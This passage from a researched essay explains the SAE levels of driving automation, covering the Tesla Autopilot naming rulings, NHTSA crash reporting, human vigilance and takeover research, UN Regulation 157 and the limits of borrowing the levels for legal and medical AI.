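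The department filed its accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. The judge found both names misleading and wrote that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026). SAE International had pointed out the same ambiguity when it advised against the term "self-driving". People use the term for a car with no driver present, for a car whose user is not driving, and for a car whose system does any part of the driving, and only the last use fits Level 2.

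The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would start. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February the department announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

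Tesla is also contesting the finding. Its complaint, dated 13 February 2026, asks a Los Angeles court to throw out the order, which it calls "deeply flawed" (Konnath 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argues that the department never proved that consumers were confused (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). The objection has some force, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's general finding about misleading system names is weaker than proof that Tesla's own customers were misled. The finding stands unless the court vacates the order.

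Buyers have had less success. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue Tesla as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The decision was about whether buyers could sue together, which is hard to do when a misleading impression builds up from many advertisements.

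California needed almost five years from the first advertisements to get Tesla to change the feature's name. European authorities got a new name faster because Tesla needed their approval to sell the feature. TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports that Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, wanted to legalise it quickly but called the name "somewhat misleading", and that Tesla agreed to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe and the UK. Chinese brands also changed their wording quickly, after a crash in March 2025 killed three people in a Xiaomi car and the industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating. A mandatory Chinese standard for Level 2 systems takes effect in 2027.

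### Crash reports by level

In American crash reporting, the level a maker claims has direct legal consequences. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires companies NHTSA has named to report certain crashes if a system at Level 2 or above was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A feature that hands control back to the driver two seconds before impact therefore still counts. NHTSA takes its definitions of the levels from the 2021 edition of J3016. A company that fails to report faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

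| What happened in the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow truck took a vehicle away | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report the following month |
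| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle crashed alone or hit something | No report | Report the following month |

NHTSA justifies the stricter rules by noting that a system at Level 3 or above performs the entire dynamic driving task. The agency also classifies a prototype by the level its maker intends it to reach, in line with SAE's test-vehicle rule, so a company can't avoid the extra reports by putting a test driver behind the wheel.

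The maker classifies its system first, and it still gains something by choosing Level 2. NHTSA discloses on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page that companies have reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and the other way round. Errors in both directions look more like confusion than strategy. Even so, companies under a legal order got the taxonomy's broadest distinction wrong, which is a reason not to take finer claims on trust.

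Level 2 crashes are also easier to miss. Private owners drive most of these cars, and some of the cars record little data, so the maker may never learn that the feature was on unless the owner mentions it. A company that collects a lot of data can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars crash just as often. NHTSA does not adjust the counts for miles driven.

In May 2026, NHTSA responded to fourteen comments on its crash-reporting order in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) and left the order unchanged. It refused one commenter's request to drop Level 2 because Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported NHTSA on this, calling mandatory reporting essential. NHTSA also declined to add independent verification or mileage to the order, and ruled marketing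 claims out of scope. It asked for approval to collect the reports for another three years and plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

NHTSA expects about 3,704 initial reports a year for Level 2 and 5,425 for Levels 3 to 5. About 2,615 of the reports for Levels 3 to 5 are for minor crashes that nobody has to report at Level 2, so the higher total does not show that the more automated cars are more dangerous or more numerous.

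### Six questions for any claimed level

Fields that borrow the scale rarely have a regulator that records failures by level, so buyers have to check a claimed level themselves. They can use these questions for a car or, by replacing "driving" with the relevant task, for a vendor's claim about legal software.

1. Which feature does the level describe? It should be one that the buyer can use now. A company's plans, its test vehicles and the hardware it has installed for later do not count.
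2. In which conditions does the level hold? The answer should be specific enough to tell the user when she has left them.
3. What must the person do while the feature is on? Look for this in the manual or contract, and if it conflicts with the advertising, follow the stricter one.
4. Who performs the fallback? Ask whether the design ever relies on a person, including one in a control centre, and how much warning that person gets. "Almost never" means that it does.
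5. What evidence supports the claim? Design documents and the maker's written commitments bear on the level. Failure records bear on reliability, and only if they come with the number of miles or tasks and an account of how the maker learns of failures.
6. Who pays when it fails? If a company claims that nobody needs to supervise its system but leaves the user liable for the system's errors, ask it to explain why.

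In *智驾宣传莫越安全红线*, 吴 (2026) describes a claim that fails the first question. At a Chinese car launch, a speaker announced that Level 3 had arrived and that people could sleep while driving. The claim was soon corrected. The cars on sale offered only Level 2, and Level 3 was not yet available. The claim would also have failed the third question, because the takeover time in a Level 3 system is meant for someone who is awake. On the sixth question, a buyer who believed the speaker and fell asleep would have been a negligent Level 2 driver.

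## Checking whether people can supervise and take over

A Level 2 feature relies on the driver to supervise it, and a Level 3 feature relies on the user to take over when asked. The levels record what the design expects of people, so a label can be correct even if hardly anyone can do what is expected. Anyone who relies on these levels, or on a scale modeled on them in another field, therefore has to check separately whether people can supervise a machine that rarely fails or take over from one at short notice. Psychologists were studying both tasks decades before cars could steer themselves.

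### Watching a system that rarely fails

A Level 2 driver must supervise the feature throughout. She may glance at the radio, as any driver does, but she can't wait for a warning, because the feature can't warn her of a hazard it hasn't recognised. She also has to judge whether the road suits the feature. Makers design Level 3 and 4 features to work only within their operational design domain, but a Level 2 feature may keep working where its maker never meant it to be used.

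In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He asked servicemen to monitor a plain dial for two hours and press a key whenever its pointer, which normally moved one step a second, jumped two steps. This happened twelve times each half hour. The servicemen missed about one jump in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that, though the jumps were no harder to see. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

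Rare signals are also easier to miss than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects in pictures, roughly as an airport screener looks for a knife. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When one picture in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30%.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate jobs because people do them unreliably, then leave people the parts that the designers can't automate. One of these parts is watching the automation. Citing Mackworth's work, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing changes. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody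 has to notice when the alarm stops working.

The operator must also take over when the automation fails. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator may lose them after years of monitoring. Automation also tends to fail in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

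Suppose a driver uses a Level 2 feature for an hour a day, and once every 10 hours the feature makes a serious error that will cause a crash unless she corrects it. She has to step in about every ten days. If engineers reduce the error rate to one in 1,000 hours, she has to step in about once every 2.7 years. Both versions are Level 2 and her duty is the same, but with the second she has to stay ready through about a thousand drives for each error she needs to correct.

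Suppose she catches 99 out of 100 errors with the first version because it keeps her on edge. It makes 100 errors in 1,000 hours, and she misses one. The second version makes one error in 1,000 hours, and if she stops watching altogether, she misses that one. The number of crashes is the same, so her lost attention has cancelled the hundredfold improvement. Few drivers stop watching entirely, and the second version will probably be safer overall, but its maker cannot assume that drivers will still catch 99 errors in 100. With a million such drivers on the road, the second version makes a thousand serious errors a day.

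Drivers become less attentive as they get used to driver assistance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT's AgeLab lent cars with driver assistance to 20 volunteers for a month. By the end, those who used Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 feature, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start, and twelve times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Only about ten people drove that car, so these figures are rough, but the increase is consistent with the laboratory work. Inagaki, who studies how people work with machines, lists related hazards at Level 2, where drivers may lose track of the traffic and of what the system is doing, trust it too much, and let their own skills decline.

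Some fields can simulate rare events during normal work. Airport security staff use X-ray machines that add images of fictitious weapons to pictures of real bags, so screeners see simulated weapons regularly and their managers can measure how many they catch. A law firm could similarly plant errors in the AI drafts its lawyers check, but nobody can safely plant errors in a car on a motorway.

### What crash investigators found

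On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber was developing the system for driverless taxis, but an operator sat behind the wheel with a duty much like a Level 2 driver's. Unlike ordinary drivers, the operator was paid and trained to watch.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the impact in its 2019 report. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it. The system classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times, and it never predicted her path correctly, partly because it dropped its record of her movement each time the classification changed. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to withhold hard braking for one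 second in such cases, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and was relying on the operator to act. The system sounded its first alert about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The operator was playing a television programme on a phone and had looked down for about a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency", and attributed both to a weak safety culture. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her job was still unreasonable, because Uber had left her alone to watch a system that usually worked and did not warn her when it failed.

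The NTSB had already found similar problems with Tesla's Autopilot. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. The board blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too heavily on the automation. It also blamed Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the feature on a road with crossing traffic, a kind of road Tesla had not intended it for. The NTSB considered force on the steering wheel a poor measure of attention, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere.

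NHTSA later reviewed 956 crashes before closing its own Autopilot investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes, and in 59 of these it had been visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for the wide range of conditions in which it would operate. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether these changes were enough.

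Crash files leave out drivers who correct an error in time, so they can't be used on their own to calculate a rate of inattention. A regulator would also need to know how often drivers successfully intervened, and few manufacturers publish that.

### The Level 3 handover, step by step

At Level 3 the person no longer has to watch the road, which removes most of the vigilance problem and shifts the difficulty to the handover. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) describes a fluid transition between human and machine control as the distinctive challenge of this level.

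Suppose a man is reading a magazine in a Level 3 car on a motorway when a lorry ahead sheds part of its load. The system must detect that it has reached a limit before it can ask him to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the United Nations' rules for approving cars that keep themselves in lane without supervision, gives a falling load as an example of an "unplanned event" and requires the system to request a takeover as soon as it detects one. If the system does not detect the load, it sends no request, and the man has no reason to look up.

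The car next issues a request to intervene, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". The car must suspend any film or game on its built-in displays as soon as the demand starts, and make the warning more insistent within four seconds. It cannot stop the driver from reading a magazine or using a phone that is not connected to the car.

The man then has to notice the request, look up and put down the magazine. He has to work out where the load is, which lanes are free, what is coming up behind, and why the car issued the request. He has to choose between braking and changing lanes, then do it after perhaps an hour without touching the controls. The human-factors researchers Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan point out that a driver can fail at any of these stages, by missing the request, misreading the scene, being unable to decide what to do, or being unable to carry out the decision.

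If he does nothing at all, the outcome depends on what the maker has built.

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request until the driver first brakes, steers or switches off the system. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, reviewed earlier experiments, most of which had staged an emergency, and found an average of about three seconds. They then tested 26 drivers in a simulator, on a motorway at 70 miles an hour with no emergency. Drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds (median 4.6) when they had been doing nothing else, and between about 3 and 21 seconds (median 6.1) when they had been reading a magazine.

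The response times in that experiment show how much people vary when a request to take over is routine, as it would be at the end of a traffic jam. The drivers had no reason to hurry, so the longest times do not show how slowly they would react to a crash ahead. A system that allowed only the median response time would be too quick for half of the drivers.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration, not only as a visual signal. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect. Studies with longer average times also had a wider spread, so a distraction that raises the average can be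 expected to delay the slowest drivers more than the average driver. The effect of practice suggests that experiments may underestimate how long real users take, since a volunteer may get several takeover requests in an afternoon, while an owner may get a critical one once in several years.

A quick response can also be a poor one. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave simulator drivers either five or seven seconds to avoid an obstacle after a request to take over. With five seconds, the drivers decided faster but generally drove worse. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to regain adequate and stable control, during which a car at 130 km/h travels more than a kilometre. By that measure, most published takeover times cover only the beginning of the handover.

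### Ten seconds in metres

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for the handover that an approval authority can check. According to the United Nations treaty record, it entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original text limited cars to 60 km/h. Since the amendments of January 2023, the regulation has allowed up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

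If the driver does not respond to a request, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", an automatic stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. Until then it keeps driving and may slow down. The regulation requires makers to aim for braking of no more than 4 metres per second squared during the stop, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The table shows the distances travelled if the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate.

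| Speed | Distance covered in ten seconds | Braking distance | Total if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | About 200 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | About 525 m |

For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, that means more than half a kilometre ahead, which is easy with a map. For a fallen load, the system can only make the request once its sensors detect the load. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve, even though it has already requested a takeover.

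The ten seconds are the shortest time the car must normally wait before it begins to stop by itself. They do not guarantee that the driver will always have ten seconds to deal with a hazard. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a burst tyre, the car may begin to stop at once. The regulation allows for the system being unable to meet the other requirements in such cases, but the system should still aim for a safe transition to the driver.

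The slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have taken longer than the ten seconds, so a car approved under Regulation 157 could have begun to stop before they took over. That is safer than the automation switching off, but braking to a halt on a motorway is also dangerous.

### Is Level 3 a sensible target?

Inagaki and Sheridan criticise the definition of Level 3 in the 2016 edition of J3016. Under that definition, the system asks the driver to take over and disengages "an appropriate time" later. The definition doesn't require that she has taken over first, so if she doesn't respond, nobody is driving.

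They compare this with a system that keeps driving until it confirms that she has taken over, and otherwise does its best to reach a minimal risk condition. Call the probability that she takes over in time *p*. Let *a* be the benefit when she does, *b* the benefit when the system handles the situation itself, and *c* the cost when nobody is in control. The expected values of the two designs are then:

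- system that switches off regardless: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- system that keeps driving until she takes over: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The second design is worth (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*) more than the first. If 98% of drivers respond, with *a* at 1, *b* at 0.5 and *c* at 20, the first design is worth 0.58 and the second 0.99, although the drivers behave identically in both. The second design is worth more unless every driver responds every time. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that Level 3, as the 2016 edition defined it, is not reasonable to build.

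They also consider letting the driver refuse to take over. Under the 2016 definition, a driver who looks up, sees a confusing scene and doubts she can handle it cannot decline, only let the time run out. With a refusal button, she could tell the system to handle the situation itself. Automatic braking while the system waits for her could also help by giving her more time and making her less likely to panic. But if the system handles emergencies better than she does, braking can make things worse by encouraging her to take over.

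The argument has a weak point in *b*, which assumes that the system can do something useful after the driver fails to respond. The system may have sent the request because a sensor had failed. If it can no longer detect the road, continuing may be hardly better than switching off, and *b* could be negative. The mathematics shows that a system should keep trying when it can, but the system may still fail.

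Inagaki and Sheridan therefore propose either rewriting Level 3 or adding a level between 3 and 4. The 2014 edition had a version of this extra level, in which a "high automation" system asked the driver several seconds in advance to take over, but could reach a minimal risk condition if she did not. The 2016 edition removed this middle case by changing Level 4 so that the system did not need the driver at all.

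The 2021 edition only partly resolves this. It keeps the line about disengaging after an appropriate time. It also describes a failure mitigation strategy, in which the vehicle stops in its lane when nobody responds, but a manufacturer could leave this out and still correctly label the feature Level 3.

### Failures the person has to notice

The Level 3 user must also react, without a request, to failures that anyone in the seat would feel. These clearly include a burst tyre but not a missing mirror glass.

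The cases in between are harder. In one of SAE International's examples, a faulty brake caliper makes a car pull slightly to the left whenever it brakes. At Level 2 the driver notices and corrects this, and at Level 4 the system does. The standard gives no Level 3 version, and it is hard to write one. The user may feel the car drift, but she is reading and doesn't know where it should be in its lane. If the system corrects the drift, she may feel nothing. To be sure of catching the fault, she would have to pay attention to how the car was driving, which Level 3 is supposed to make unnecessary.

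Even professionals can struggle to take over when automation disconnects unexpectedly. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had years of training and, at 35,000 feet, minutes rather than seconds to respond. The pilot who took over made excessive control inputs, the aircraft stalled, and everyone on board died. Most drivers have had no training in taking over from automation.

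### Monitoring, notice and automatic stops

Makers and regulators have three main responses. The first is to monitor the user. SAE International considers monitoring most useful at Levels 2 and 3, since drivers have not misused Level 1 features much and systems at Levels 4 and 5 do not need the user. Regulation 157 requires monitoring. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt, the car must ask the driver to take over. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over.

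At Level 3, drivers are allowed to look away from the road. Driver monitoring can detect that a driver is asleep, but it cannot establish that she would understand the traffic if she looked up. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to watch the road, so a camera can also detect when she looks away, though it can mistake a daydreaming driver for an attentive one. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and found 11 of them poor and only one acceptable.

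The second reply is to give longer notice. If ten seconds is enough for most people but not the slowest, a system could give 30. At 130 km/h this means asking the driver to take over more than a kilometre ahead. That is possible for a motorway exit or for roadworks already on a map, but a car's own sensors can't detect debris or sudden fog that far away. Lower speeds help more, because 30 seconds of notice at 60 km/h covers only 500 metres, and a car in a slow queue can usually stop before it reaches the hazard.

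The third reply, automatic stopping, does the most to fix Level 3 because it covers cases where the person never responds. It also moves the feature towards Level 4, where the system can always perform the fallback itself. The two levels can look alike from outside because a car at either may stop in its lane.

A dependable automatic stop makes the person's role much easier, because she no longer has to prevent a crash within seconds and a slow response only delays the trip. A designer who copies Level 3 into another field should first ask whether the system can stop safely and wait. If it can, the design can tolerate people who respond slowly or not at all. Otherwise, the designer needs evidence that nearly everyone responds in time, even when the request is the first in years.

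A legal duty to take over is not evidence that a person can do so. British legislation creates a "user-in-charge" who must respond to requests to take over, but this duty does not make people respond faster.

### Level 3 on the market

Few Level 3 cars have reached the road, and their makers have mostly limited them to conditions in which a handover is easy. Honda was first, in March 2021, with a version of its Legend saloon that could drive itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 50 km/h. It leased only 100 of them, in Japan. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot received its German approval only at the end of 2021, although 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese technology report, calls it the world's first legal production system at this level. BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with a feature for its 7 Series that worked at up to 60 km/h.

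Mercedes-Benz took Drive Pilot to Nevada and California in 2023. The driver could watch films or play games, and the company accepted responsibility for accidents while the system was on. But the system worked only on congested motorways with detailed maps, in daylight and good weather, and according to WardsAuto at no more than 40 miles an hour in the United States. EVMagz reports that drivers had ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 180 metres in that time. Germany later allowed the system to operate at up to 95 km/h.

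Buyers paid between €5,000 and €9,000 for Drive Pilot in Germany, or $2,500 a year in the United States, and seldom used it. In January 2026 InsideEVs reported that Mercedes-Benz was pausing the system and would leave it out of the updated S-Class. EVMagz, citing the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, attributes this to high costs, technical complexity and limited demand. In November Jörg Burzer, the company's chief technology officer, told journalists that the early Level 3 system had been of limited practical use. Mercedes-Benz would concentrate on advanced Level 2 and then go directly to Level 4, which Burzer expects in production cars only after 2030. 深蓝财经's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进太超前，将绕过L3直攻L4* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company that launches a technology too early may have to go back and study what customers need.

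Mercedes-Benz did not say that drivers had failed to take over, so its retreat is not direct evidence for Inagaki and Sheridan's argument, but the two are probably connected. Requiring low speeds, good weather and a vehicle ahead to follow makes a handover safer, and it also restricted Drive Pilot to traffic jams, which made it hard to sell. Buyers would value a Level 3 feature more if it worked at full speed in rain, but they would find it much harder to take over when it reached its limits.

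The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights from the start of a trip to its end. It is a Level 2 feature, and the driver is responsible. Mercedes-Benz has replaced a system that occasionally required the driver to take over within ten seconds with one that needs constant attention but may seldom seem to, which brings back the vigilance problem Mackworth measured.

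China is moving the other way. In December 2025 it conditionally approved its first two Level 3 passenger cars, one from Changan for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand for roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. The first users were selected companies, not private buyers. In August 2026 the government announced a mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking, and requires makers to test their systems in simulation, on test grounds and on public roads, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

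Under the standard, an automated system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver doing the same driving. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is able to take over, and show clearly when the system is ready, on or off. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre by itself, which China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) describes as a predefined sequence that brings the car to the safest possible state. J3016 leaves this ability optional at Level 3, but the Chinese and UN rules both require it, which is close to the revision that Inagaki and Sheridan asked for.

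## Checking whether another field resembles driving

Whether the SAE levels can work in another field depends on features of driving so ordinary that the SAE committee had little reason to spell them out in J3016. For example, when a handover fails on a motorway, the car can usually brake to a halt, but a surgical robot halfway through an operation may have no such option. Five of these features follow from the standard's definitions, and a sixth comes from evidence on how people supervise machines.

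### What the levels take for granted

| What driving provides | Levels that depend on it |
|---|---|
| One task with a fixed boundary | 1 to 5 |
| Subtasks that a person and a system can divide between them | 1 and 2 |
| Operating conditions that a designer can state and the system can detect | 3 and 4 |
| A person who can take over in the time available | 1 to 3 |
| A safe state in which to stop | 4 and 5 |
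| Errors that show themselves soon | 1 and 2 |

A field that lacks one of these loses the levels that depend on it, and may still be able to use the others.

Every level above 0 describes how much of the dynamic driving task the system performs, so the task needs an agreed boundary. SAE International takes that boundary from J. A. Michon, who divided driving into planning a trip, tactical effort, such as choosing a speed or changing lanes, and operational effort, the small, almost reflexive corrections to steering and brakes. The dynamic driving task consists of the tactical and operational parts, which are much the same for a taxi, a delivery van and a family car. The software behind a driverless taxi fleet may also choose routes, times and destinations, but those choices don't affect its level.

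If a field has no agreed definition of the task being automated, each vendor can define it as whatever its own product does. Suppose one accounting program enters invoices without help, and another closes a company's books but needs an accountant to check the result. Under the vendors' definitions, the invoice program would be Level 4 and the more capable program would be Level 2.

Levels 1 and 2 exist because a car's sideways and forward movements have separate controls, so a system can hold the speed while the driver steers. The split is imperfect even in driving, because adaptive cruise control has to detect the car ahead, so a Level 1 system also does a little of the watching. Translation does not divide this way. A translator chooses each word in light of the whole passage, so she can't hand the vocabulary to a machine and keep the meaning for herself. A scale for that kind of work could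 define Levels 1 and 2 only vaguely, as "some help" and "more help".

Features at Levels 3 and 4 must not start outside their operational design domain and must monitor its limits while they are on. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless lorry carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route and only in daylight. The lorry can detect whether it is on the route and whether it is dark. By contrast, a program in another field might be restricted by its maker to "routine cases". If the program can't recognise an unusual case, the user has to check every case before handing it over, a task that J3016 assigns only to drivers at Levels 1 and 2. If nobody can write down the conditions, Levels 4 and 5 become the same level, since only the conditions separate them.

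Under the standard, the person who takes over must be "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle". This is easy to take for granted in driving, because most adults in rich countries have learned the task and a driver can see most of what she needs through the windscreen. SAE International describes one case in which she might not manage. If a Level 4 system is driving a car in a fast convoy with very small gaps and the user asks to drive, the system may wait until it has left the convoy, because people may be unable to drive safely that close together.

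In other work, the state of the job is not visible at a glance. Someone who takes over a calculation after 200 steps has to find out what the system has done and why before she can do anything useful. If she has only ten seconds to take over, or has never learned to do the work by hand, she cannot be the fallback that Level 3 requires.

If a system can stop safely, people have more time to deal with a problem. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops because an object ahead looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to go on. Because the vehicle has already stopped, a slow response from the assistant puts no one in danger. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in health care, that a pause may be acceptable in low-risk work, but the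 same event in surgery would require an immediate handover. Where stopping is dangerous, a system can reach Level 4 only if it can finish the job by itself whatever happens, which is much harder than pulling over. Some fields are easier than driving in this respect, since a program that sorts photographs, for example, can stop at any moment.

J3016's examples of supervision rely on errors being visible, though the standard never states this requirement. When adaptive cruise control lets the gap to the car ahead close on a bend, the driver can see it happening and learns something about where the feature fails.

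When a wrong result looks just like a right one, the supervisor has to check the result, not just watch the software work. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand and software does it in a minute. If mistakes are obvious, a five-minute check finds them and the user saves 54 minutes. If she can find a mistake only by redoing most of the job, the check takes perhaps 50 minutes and she saves nine. She will be tempted to skip it, and doing so will have no immediate consequence to discourage her. The maker's failure records will also look good, because people don't report errors they haven't noticed.

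### Four ways to get a scale

A designer who finds that her field differs from driving doesn't have to start from the SAE levels. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020), which proposed the best-known levels for legal AI, lists four options: using a generic scale unchanged, adapting a generic scale to the field, building a new scale, or converting one from another field.

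Eliot's example of a generic scale, which he credits to Parasuraman and colleagues, has ten steps. At the first step the computer offers no help, and at the tenth it decides everything and ignores the human. In between, it may suggest one option, carry out the suggestion if the human approves, or allow the human a limited time to veto it. None of the steps is specific to roads, so they transfer easily to other fields. However, a designer would have to add operating conditions and what happens after a failure.

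Eliot writes that in theory the route does not matter if the result suits the field, but that in practice the starting point can influence the result and leave "ill-advised or unwelcomed artifacts" in it. He still takes the fourth route, converting the SAE levels, because they are a widely accepted "gold standard".

He also thinks the SAE committee anticipated such reuse, since one of its guiding principles was to be useful across disciplines, including law. This seems to be a misreading. The principle lists "engineering, law, media, and public discourse", which are groups of people who need to talk to one another about driving. The levels cover motor vehicles on roads, and the standard's definition of a motor vehicle excludes anything that runs only on rails, so the committee probably wasn't considering uses as far from driving as contracts.

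A feature needlessly carried over from the SAE levels is easy to recognise once someone looks for it, because nothing in the new field explains it. Six levels starting at zero are one example, unless the new field happens to have five dividing lines. The words "conditional" and "high" are another if the new scale doesn't define the condition.

### The levels for medical robots

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy "to stimulate discussions", and these became one of the most influential borrowed scales. Twelve people wrote it, mostly robotics researchers but also a neurosurgeon and a science-fiction writer. They cited J3016, noted that medicine had no equivalent, and offered their scale as "one possible framework".

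| Number | The person's part at the SAE level | What the medical robot does | The person's part at the medical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drives | Follows the user's commands, as a remotely operated surgical robot does | Makes every movement |
| 1 | Does the rest of the driving and supervises | Guides or steadies the user's movements | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Watches the road and supervises | Performs a set task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task, monitors it and steps in if needed |
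| 3 | May look away, but must take over when asked | Proposes strategies and performs the task "without close oversight" | Chooses or approves the strategy |
| 4 | Nothing | Makes medical decisions, like a trainee surgeon | Supervises, as a senior surgeon would |
| 5 | Nothing | Performs an entire operation | Nothing |

The SAE scale and Yang and colleagues' scale match fairly well up to Level 2 but differ from Level 3 on. At SAE Level 3, the person's work comes at the end, when the system asks her to take over, whereas at Yang and colleagues' Level 3 she approves the plan at the beginning.

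Nobody needs to supervise a Level 4 taxi, but a Level 4 surgical robot operates under a qualified doctor's supervision. Yang and colleagues write that the doctor is still in control "to a significant extent" at all levels from 1 to 4. A hospital manager who knows that Level 4 taxis drive with nobody at the wheel could reasonably conclude that a Level 4 robot does not need a surgeon in the room. Going by the editorial's wording, supervision even seems to increase between Level 3, which needs no close oversight, and Level 4, which needs a senior surgeon.

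The mismatch arises because an SAE level rises as the system takes over more of the driving and then the fallback when something goes wrong, while the medical level rises as the robot makes more of the decisions. The medical scale doesn't include a fallback, a safe stopping state or operating conditions. Yang and colleagues recognized part of the problem. They wrote that the key issue is that medical robots, unlike autonomous cars, face a "practically limitless" range of tasks, environments, technology and risk, and noted that Level 3 could mean very different things for a home-assistance robot and a surgical one. But their scale doesn't account for these differences.

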